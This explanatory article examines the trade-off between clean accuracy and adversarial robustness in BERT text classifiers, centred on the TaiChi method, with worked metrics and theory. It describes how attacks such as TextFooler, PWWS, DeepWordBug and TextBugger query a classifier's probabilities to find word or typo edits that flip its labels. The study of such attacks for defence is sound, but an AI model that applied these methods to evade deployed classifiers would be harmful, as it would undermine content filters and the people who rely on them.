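# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in text classifiers: serving a clean-trained model fused with an adversarially trained one

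## What do clean accuracy and adversarial robustness measure in a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news item. A common way to build one is to take a language model such as Google's BERT, which has already been trained extensively on general text, and train it further ("fine-tune" it) on labelled examples. Such classifiers correctly label more than nine in ten ordinary texts on standard test sets. But many fail when someone changes a few words to cause an error, even when a human reader would give the altered text the same label.

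Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a classifier labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep the right label when a text has been edited to fool it. Training for robustness often lowers clean accuracy. One way to reduce that drop is to train two models side by side, one on ordinary text and one on adversarially edited text, with a loss that pulls their predictions together, and then deploy only the first. *TaiChi* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind built on BERT.

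### From text to label

The classifier in TaiChi has a common layout. An encoder, which is the language model itself, takes the text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each. The average of those vectors stands for the whole text. A final layer turns the average into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

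$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{a_k}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the answer. (Chen and colleagues use the word "logits" for numbers that already add up to 1, so their logits are probabilities in the usual vocabulary.)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for a text with correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. If the logits for a review are 2 for positive and 0 for negative, softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The loss is then 0.13 if the review is positive and 2.13 if it is negative, and training changes the model's weights much more in the negative case. The loss covers only the texts in the training set, and it doesn't directly control how the probabilities change when one word of such a text changes.

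Replacing one word with a synonym can reverse a classifier's label. Chen and colleagues' BERT classifier labels the film review fragment "perfect performance by xxx" positive, but labels it negative when "spotless" replaces "perfect". *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) contains an earlier, nearly identical pair, on which the classifier went from 99% positive to 100% negative, so its confidence could not be used to detect the error.

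### Four attack methods

An attack method is a program that edits a text, within limits that are supposed to keep its meaning, until the classifier's answer changes. Morris and colleagues break these programs into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search that chooses among them. The goal of DeepWordBug, PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger here is to produce any wrong label. All four can work without the model's weights. They send altered texts to the model, use the probabilities it returns to work out which words matter most to the answer, and change those first.

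DeepWordBug, an attack introduced by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, makes typos by swapping two neighbouring letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one, so that "artist" becomes "artsit" or "artst". It limits the edit distance, roughly the number of character changes between the two texts, on the theory that readers can still recognise a word with a typo. Older word-based models use a fixed dictionary and give every word outside it the same "unknown" vector, so a typo in the key word removes the information that word carried. BERT splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are in its vocabulary, which reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

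Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), replaces only whole words, because a spell-checker could undo misspellings. For each word, PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and picks the one that most reduces the probability of the correct class. It then ranks the words by that reduction, weighted by how much the probability falls when the original word is replaced with "unknown". It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another. PWWS relies mostly on WordNet to preserve meaning, and the meaning is only loosely preserved. In one published example, "funny" becomes "laughable" in a favourable review of a comedy.

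TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), adds more checks. It ranks words by deleting each in turn and measuring the effect. For an important word, it collects up to 50 near neighbours from existing word vectors that had been adjusted to bring synonyms together. It keeps those with the same part of speech and discards any that move the sentence too far from the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors for comparison. If any remaining candidates change the predicted label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it picks the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class and moves on to the next word.

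*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixes both kinds of edit. It tries five changes to each important word and keeps the most damaging one. "Foolish" can become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". A sentence-similarity threshold limits the total change, and human readers in the user study correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

Chen and colleagues ran all four attacks from the TextAttack toolkit, whose versions differ somewhat from the originals. TextAttack's PWWS leaves out the name swaps and does not check sentence similarity. It only forbids changing a word twice and changing stop words such as "the".

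It is doubtful that these limits preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the edits had kept the original meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below the researchers' bar of 4 ("agree"). One edit changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, which might well lead an honest reader to change the label too. When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Many of the failures these attacks expose therefore depend on edits that a careful reader would reject. The attacks remain useful for comparing defences under the same rules, but the scores are a poor estimate of how often a classifier would fail on texts that mean the same thing.

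### Three measures on ten reviews

Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack has tried to alter them. Some papers call it accuracy under attack or after-attack accuracy. The attack success rate has a different denominator, which includes only the texts that the attack tried to flip and so excludes those the classifier had already got wrong.

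| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by the attack | 6 | 4 |
| Still correct | 3 | 4 |
| Clean accuracy | 9/10 = 90% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Attack success rate | 6/9 = 67% | 4/8 = 50% |

Model B gives up one ordinary review and gains one attacked review. On the same set of texts the three numbers obey a simple identity:

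$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Robust accuracy measured this way can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. A poor classifier can also have a low attack success rate, because a model that classifies few texts correctly leaves few correct predictions for the attack to flip.

Published figures fit the identity about as well as expected. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared defences on AG News, a set of news items in four topics. Their undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, and TextFooler succeeded against it 79.6% of the time. The identity gives a robust accuracy of 19.3%, close to the 19.1% they report. A gap that small could come just from measuring clean accuracy and attack results on different samples.

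### Why a robust accuracy needs an attack beside it

That 19.1% is one of three published figures for BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler. Jin and colleagues, who invented the attack, reported 12.5%, and Chen and colleagues reported 10.0%. Clean accuracy was nearly identical in the three papers, between 94.2% and 94.5%, but the attack rules differed. Li and colleagues let the attack change at most 30% of the words in an AG News text, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and capped the number of queries to the model at 50 times the length of the text. Jin and colleagues' original version has no cap on the share of words changed, and it changed 22% on average. The stricter rules probably account for much of the difference, though each group also trained its own copy of BERT.

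Changing the attack matters even more. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, Chen and colleagues' undefended BERT scored 92.6% on clean text. Its accuracy fell to 37.3% under TextBugger, 21.1% under DeepWordBug, 16.0% under PWWS and 7.1% under TextFooler. In the TextAttack paper, an LSTM, which is an older type of network, fell from 77.3% clean accuracy to 2.2% under TextFooler but only to 64.6% under HotFlip, an attack that limits how many words it may change. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) also reports lower accuracy under TextFooler than under A2T, an attack designed for use during training. These results don't prove that TextFooler has the best search method. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate may come from looser constraints.

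A statement about robustness should also name the model, because the attack uses that model's own probabilities to search for edits. A test without such a search is weak. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a fixed list of edits to text messages barely changed the confidence of a spam classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. This is mild evidence of robustness at best, because nobody searched for edits that would work on that classifier.

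Even a thorough search for adversarial examples gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that finding the worst permitted change to every input is usually intractable, so researchers have to approximate it. A classifier that withstands TextFooler's changes to a text might still misclassify that text under a better attack with the same constraints. Carlini and colleagues also ask for an explicit threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. Without those details, a robust accuracy of 20% has no definite meaning.

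### Two ways to train against attacks

Adversarial data augmentation is the simpler defence. The developer runs an attack on the training texts and adds the altered versions to the training set under their original labels, so "spotless performance" is added as a positive example alongside "perfect performance". Its weakness is that the attack adds only one or a few variants of each sentence, while a 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has $6^{20}$ variants, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

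Embedding-space adversarial training leaves the text alone and perturbs the word vectors. One cannot add 0.01 to the word "perfect", but one can add it to each coordinate of the vector that represents "perfect" inside the model. Training then solves a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

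Here $E(x)$ is the word vectors of text $x$, $\delta$ is a shift no larger than $\epsilon$, $f_\theta$ is the rest of the model with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximization finds the shift that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that shift.

Training methods only approximate the inner part. The approximation that needs the least compute, used in *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors and moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a vector begins (0.20, −0.50), the gradient there is (0.3, −0.1) and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the shifted vector begins (0.21, −0.51). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The shifted vector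 usually doesn't correspond to any word, so Chen and colleagues call such examples "virtual" and reserve "real text" for edited sentences. The term "adversarial training" covers training on either kind of example, so readers have to check which kind a paper uses.

### KL divergence

A loss that pulls two models together needs a number for how far apart their predictions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same classes,

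$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{c} P_c \log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose one model gives a review probabilities $P = (0.9,\ 0.1)$ for positive and negative, and another is undecided, with $Q = (0.5,\ 0.5)$. With natural logarithms,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

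The two results differ because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. In the second line, the undecided model gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 while the confident model gives it only 0.1, so the term for "negative" dominates. Anyone writing a KL loss therefore has to choose which model comes first.

If $P$ puts all its probability on the correct class $y$, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ reduces to $-\log Q_y$, the ordinary cross-entropy training loss. Matching labels is therefore a special case of matching a second model's probabilities, which can be spread over several classes.

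### Three models behind one phrase

"Trained on clean data" can describe two different classifiers. A clean-only model has no adversarial text in any part of its training. A fused clean model, such as the one TaiChi deploys, learns its labels only from clean text, but its other losses connect it to adversarial text and to a second model. Chen and colleagues' wording obscures this difference when they describe one reduced version of TaiChi as "trained exclusively on clean samples", although a KL loss connects it to a model that learns from adversarial samples. An adversarial-only model has only adversarial texts in its labelled training data.

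| Model | Texts in the label loss | Other contact with adversarial text | Second model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-only | Clean | None | No |
| Adversarial-only, trained alone | Adversarial | None | No |
| Fused clean | Clean | Through the other losses | Yes |

Chen and colleagues also use a clean-only model to produce the adversarial examples in TaiChi's training data. They fine-tune a classifier on clean text, attack it, and keep the altered texts that change a correct answer into a wrong one. The examples therefore reflect the mistakes of one particular clean-only model under one attack.

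## Why does a model trained on clean text classify clean text more accurately?

A classifier does best on texts like the ones it learned from, so a clean-only model has an advantage on clean text. In practice the advantage is large, even though training on attacked reviews ought to teach much the same thing, since each one keeps the original's label and should keep its meaning. On SST-2, Chen and colleagues' clean-only BERT had a clean accuracy of 92.6%, while the adversarial-only BERT they trained on PWWS texts had 76.7%. On a test set of about 1,800 sentences, the adversarial-only model makes roughly 290 more mistakes.

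Researchers have proposed several causes, and the remedy depends on which is correct. Relabelling should help if the cause is bad labels, as should collecting more data if the cause is too little of it. But if accuracy and robustness depend on different features of the input, no training method can fully achieve both. Most of the theory and controlled experiments concern images, where an attack changes each pixel slightly, so they apply only indirectly to text.

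### Two populations of text

Chen and colleagues argue that attacked and ordinary texts come from different distributions, with different word choice and sentence structure, so one model has to fit both. As evidence, they plotted BERT's sentence vectors for SST-2. The PWWS-attacked versions lay apart from the originals, and most were far from the decision boundary, where the model's prediction switches from positive to negative.

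In their measurements under TextFooler, the mean squared difference between the vectors of a sentence and its attacked version was 0.039 in BERT before any fine-tuning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on clean text. The difference between sentences with opposite labels also rose, from 0.107 to 0.594. Fine-tuning seems to stretch the vector space along the direction that separates praise from criticism, and the attack picks words that move a sentence along that direction. This suggests that most of the gap between original and attacked sentences comes from clean training, and only a small part from unusual wording alone.

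The plot is also partly circular as evidence. TaiChi's adversarial training set keeps only edits that flip the predicted label, and any such edit must put the vector on the wrong side of the boundary.

Because of that selection, a new model on a two-class task could fit the training set perfectly by reversing the clean model's answers, but it would label only about 7% of clean test sentences correctly. The adversarial-only model did not fully learn this rule, since its clean accuracy was 76.7%. But learning it even partly would have lowered that accuracy, and Chen and colleagues did not check for this. Rerunning the attack against the current model throughout training would remove the shortcut, because the texts that fool the model would keep changing.

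Mismatch is a good explanation for the adversarial-only model's result, but a weaker one for the smaller drop in clean accuracy under adversarial data augmentation, because a large model can usually learn two kinds of text at once, such as film reviews and restaurant reviews, as long as the labels agree.

The two tasks may still interfere inside the model. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) gives the same two-distributions explanation for image classifiers and, although it does not test it directly, reports a relevant experiment. Setting to zero the 5% of weights that adversarial training had pushed hardest in an image model reduced robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered them only to 39.5% and 81.8%. Both kinds of accuracy depend heavily on the same weights, so an update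 that helps one could easily damage the other.

### Labels that no longer fit

Chen and colleagues consider label conflict more important. They think the problem with adversarial data augmentation is that it gives an attacked text the original's label with full confidence, even though the model's representation of that text has moved far from the original's. To test this, they trained a third model on PWWS texts with soft labels, which were the probabilities the clean-only model had assigned. For example, "Spotless performance by xxx" had a hard label of 100% positive and a soft label of 80% negative and 20% positive.

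| Training texts | Labels | Clean accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct class | 92.6% |
| PWWS | Original text's class | 76.7% |
| PWWS | Clean-only model's probabilities | 88.9% |

The soft labels recovered 12.2 of the 15.9 lost points, which Chen and colleagues take as support for their concern about hard labels.

The support is only suggestive, because the soft labels changed two things at once. They removed the confident hard labels, and they also trained the third model to reproduce the clean-only model's outputs, including its errors, which is distillation. A student that copies a good clean classifier closely enough, even on strange texts, will also classify clean text well, but it will learn that "spotless performance" is probably negative. Chen and colleagues report no robust accuracy for this model, so it may have regained its clean accuracy by losing the robustness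 that training on attacked texts was meant to provide. They also tested only one dataset and one attack.

A better test, without the clean model, would have people relabel the attacked texts, discard those whose label had changed, and train a new model on the rest with hard labels. If the new model's clean accuracy came close to 92.6%, wrong labels would explain why the adversarially trained model is less accurate on clean text. Chen and colleagues did not run this test, but several human studies give a rough idea of how many texts the filter would remove.

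Estimates of how often attacked texts keep their label vary a lot. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues had people label 100 attacked film reviews and 100 attacked sentence pairs, along with the originals. The labels of the attacked and original versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, used a much larger sample of 5,581 attacked texts, each rated by five crowd workers. Only 67.6% kept their label, with a range of 61.1% to 73.9% depending on the attack. Some of the changed labels must reflect ordinary disagreement, since people also differ over unaltered reviews, but that is unlikely to explain all of them.

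Studies that asked about meaning found even less agreement. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants rated meaning preservation 2.11 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and PWWS produced the least clear texts of any attack. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, for every attack tested and whether or not they could see the surrounding text. The wording of the question probably explains some of the contrast with Jin and colleagues, who asked whether the two texts were similar. Morris and colleagues criticise that question, because a review can stay very similar even when its verdict is reversed.

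For training, the share of changed labels matters most, and these studies put it between 8% and a third. These errors do more harm than random mislabelling because the attack changes the words that decide the sentiment. In the PWWS example where "funny" became "laughable", a model trained on the favourable label learns to treat "laughable" as praise, and then misclassifies an unattacked review that calls a film laughable. Such label conflict very likely explains part of the clean accuracy that text classifiers lose in adversarial training, though nobody has measured how much.

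### Features that predict well and break easily

Perfect labels might not remove the cost either. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which every highly accurate classifier is fragile. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

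Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will find that average because it is more accurate than the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

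Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier escapes this. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of these, so on at least four fifths it must follow the weak features over the strong one. An attacker can then take the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right and reverse their weak features. These inputs look exactly like clean members of the other class with a wrong strong feature, so the classifier mislabels at least four fifths of them. It gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19%, and the remaining inputs cannot raise the limit. More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the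 data distribution.

One objection is that the attacker in this problem is too powerful. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the shifted inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition, but acknowledges that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. The objection has some merit, because after the shift the weak features look just like those of the other class, and someone who knew the distribution perfectly would usually change the label too. Similarly, when an attack changes "funny" to "laughable", it removes the evidence for the original label, but the classifier's answer is still scored against that label.

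Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real images. They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, meaning $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps the classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to cause errors.

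In their main experiment, they altered each training image very slightly so that a standard model assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new model only on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet |
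|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, everything a person can see in the training images suggests the wrong label, yet the model still learned a good deal about real images. It must have learned this from the tiny alterations, so they contain patterns that predict the class of ordinary images. An adversarially trained model has to stop relying on these patterns, so it loses whatever accuracy they provided.

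TaiChi's soft-label test has a similar design. An attacked text that the clean model misclassified gets a label leaning towards the wrong class, and a model trained on such texts still does well on clean ones. If the comparison holds, the 88.9% could mean that the clean model's outputs on attacked texts contain most of what it learned about ordinary texts, including fragile patterns. That would explain the result without label conflict. The comparison is loose, though, because soft labels carry more information than a single class and BERT has already learned a lot about language in pretraining.

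Other researchers dispute how much this account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not exploit such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws in one particular set of weights. Fixing such a flaw need not reduce clean accuracy. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" probably exploits both a non-robust feature and a flaw, since it removes a word that does predict praise and inserts one that the model has got wrong. A model could learn the true sense of "spotless" without losing clean accuracy, but learning to rely less on "perfect" might reduce it.

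### Do the classes leave room for both?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) argues that the trade-off is avoidable for standard image datasets. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the attacker can move an image by less than $r$. A classifier that labels every input with the class of the nearest possible image is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because an attacked image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label can't change.

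They then measured the distances between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the usual attack changes each pixel value by at most 0.031, and the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, more than three times the required 0.062. The smallest distance was 0.094, in house-number images, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. The classes in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues overlap, so they have no such gap.

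This is good evidence that the image benchmarks themselves do not force the trade-off. It does not show how to train an accurate and robust classifier, because the nearest-class rule assumes knowledge of every image a class could contain. Yang and colleagues also note that they measured finite datasets, not the underlying distributions. They blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. Their robust models did much worse on test images than on training images, and dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed that gap for some of them.

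Text may well leave less room between classes. The theorem holds for any measure of distance, including the number of permitted word swaps. But if "funny" may become "laughable", then "a funny film" and "a laughable film" are one swap apart despite their opposite sentiments, and no classifier can resist the attack on the first while also labelling the second correctly as a real review. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) met the same problem in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* when they considered treating all interchangeable words as one word. Their lists gave each word up to eight close neighbours and were supposed to keep antonyms far apart, but chains of neighbours joined 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attacker who may replace each word only once can't follow such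 a chain to its end, but somewhere between "good" and "bad" a single swap must change praise to blame. Short sentences like those in SST-2 are probably the most exposed, because long reviews have other words that show the sentiment.

Where classes do overlap, the loss can persist however much data there is. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves this for a simplified relative of the network type behind BERT, which learns each new task from labelled examples in its input. The inputs in each class follow a bell curve in many dimensions. If feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, and the features vary independently, the best weights are

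$$\text{for clean accuracy: } \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i} \qquad\qquad \text{for robust accuracy: } \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's budget. Clean training gives a large weight to any feature with a small variance, even when its mean is small too. A small shift can cancel such a feature, so robust training gives it less weight.

For example, suppose that two features have means 1 and 0.3 and variances 1 and 0.01. Setting $\tau = 1$ then corresponds to an attacker who can move an input by 0.58. The clean weights are 1 and 30, and the robust weights are 0.50 and 0.30. These weights give the following accuracies.

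| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Robust weights | 88.0% | 69.2% |

Both rows assume unlimited data. The loss of clean accuracy disappears in the special case where all the features that carry information have the same variance, because adding $\tau$ then shrinks every weight by the same factor and leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged. Kumano also trained ordinary transformers on two-class image tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

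Yang and colleagues and Kumano make different assumptions about the data, so their results do not contradict each other. *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory* (Wang, Aeron and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally that, if every possible classifier is allowed, the lowest achievable worst-case loss equals the greatest uncertainty about the label that an attacker can create with permitted changes. The fundamental trade-off therefore depends on how the data are distributed and which changes are permitted. For text, researchers partly choose which changes to permit. Loose synonym rules let an attacker turn praise into criticism, and can force a trade-off that stricter rules would avoid.

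### Too few examples

A classifier that is both accurate on clean inputs and adversarially robust may exist but be hard to learn from a limited training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which also concerns images, gives this as the reason researchers struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an example in which the correct answer follows a staircase, flat on each step and higher on the next. With a few examples, ordinary training draws a straight line that is roughly right everywhere. Robust training must also keep the answer flat around each example, which is correct locally but can push the fitted curve far off where there are no examples. With examples on every step, the robust fit would become better than the ordinary one. The gap in clean error between the two methods shrank as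 the training set grew.

The extra examples don't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a robust model then trains on those as well. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that for linear regression, the resulting robust model has no higher clean error than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 images, the method improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size tested. It works by bringing the robust model's predictions closer to the ordinary model's on unlabelled data. The soft labels in TaiChi's test also came from a clean model, which is another reason to think the recovered accuracy came from the clean model's predictions and not from removing a label conflict.

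In image experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were very few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added images, and eventually the adversarially trained model fell behind. This seems to conflict with the idea that more data helps the robust model catch up, but both patterns could hold for different amounts of data. When data are very scarce, altered examples are useful extra training data. With more data the ordinary model overtakes the robust one, and with far more the robust model may catch up, though Kumano's result suggests it might never do so completely.

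### Models that fail to fit their own training texts

If scarce data were the whole story, robust models would label their training texts almost perfectly and stumble only on new ones. Jia and colleagues found something different in text. They wanted a guarantee against every combination of permitted word swaps, but a typical film review in the IMDB dataset has about $10^{31}$ combinations, far too many to try. So they replaced each word's vector with a range of values wide enough to cover all its permitted substitutes, then passed the ranges through the network to get an upper limit $U$ on the loss that any combination could cause. Training lowers a mixture of the ordinary loss $L$ and that limit:

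$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,U$$

Compared with ordinary training, the method raised a convolutional network's accuracy against a search for harmful swaps from about 8% to 75%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. (Convolutional networks are an older and much smaller type of model than BERT.) On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a simpler network's clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%.

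The IMDB model classified only 86% of its own unaltered training reviews correctly, while the ordinary model did better than that on reviews it had never seen. Jia and colleagues made the network wider and then deeper, and it still underfitted. A shortage of data can't explain this, because more reviews would not help a model that fails to fit the ones it has. A simple shortage of capacity doesn't explain it well either, since larger networks had the same problem.

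Jia and colleagues suggest that the huge number of possible swaps adds a lot of noise, though they note that a large enough network should still fit the training set. Better optimization or a tighter limit might also help. The limit is a plausible cause because the ranges include many vectors that belong to no word, so the network has to resist attacks that nobody could write. Label conflict may contribute too, since training covered every listed neighbour, including swaps that a language-model filter would have rejected as nonsense. Fine-tuning BERT on a fixed set of attacked texts involves no such ranges, so the 8-point loss is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose with TaiChi or adversarial data augmentation.

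Adversarial training can also attack some examples more strongly than robustness requires. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined training images that a model labels correctly but that lie close to its decision boundary. Conventional adversarial training attacks these images at full strength, like all the others. Weakening the attack on them improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy, while weakening it on images far from the boundary badly reduced robustness. The researchers conclude that full-strength attacks on borderline images mostly make the boundary more complicated. At least for images, then, some clean accuracy is lost with almost no gain in robustness. Lukewarm reviews would be a natural place to look for the same effect in text, since swapping a single word often changes how a model classifies them.

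## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost in practice?

In published measurements, the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy ranges from a drop of 20 points to a gain of nearly eight, the latter on one very small dataset. Gains on larger datasets are mostly around one point or less. Much of the variation comes from how far the adversarial training examples are from ordinary text and how much weight the training loss gives to ordinary text. The task, the amount of training data, the pretrained model and the way researchers chose their settings also matter.

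### Small shifts that raised clean accuracy

The first work on embedding-space training for text had nothing to do with defence. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, wanted a regulariser, meaning a technique that keeps a model from fitting accidents of its training set. They pointed out that an attacker presumably has no access to the word vectors anyway. For each text they computed the gradient $g$ of the correct class's log probability with respect to the word vectors, and took one step of fixed length against it:

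$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

They then added the loss on the shifted text to the ordinary loss. A "virtual" version penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the original and the shifted text. This needs no label, so the model can also train on unlabelled texts.

On IMDB film reviews, the labelled version of adversarial training cut an LSTM's error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, and the virtual version cut it to 5.91%. Random shifts on the labelled reviews only reduced it to 7.20%. In the plain model, "bad" was one of the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words fit the same places in a sentence. After adversarial training it was the nineteenth, which suggests that the worst-case shifts helped because the model had to move such words apart to keep its prediction the same under a small shift.

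Accuracy fell in only one case. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets, virtual adversarial training raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while the version that uses labels lowered it to 16.8%. The dataset had about 9,600 labelled training snippets, and the researchers added 7.9 million unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues think the training loss on the unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on the labels, so the model learned to make stable predictions at the expense of correct ones.

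*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to large pretrained models. While PGD trains only on the final shifted vectors, FreeLB averages the training gradient over the points along the way, which adds almost no computation. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4, but accuracy on SST-2 rose only from 93.5% to 93.6%. With RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same type, SST-2 accuracy rose from 96.56% to 96.79%, a gain of two sentences in a development set of 872.

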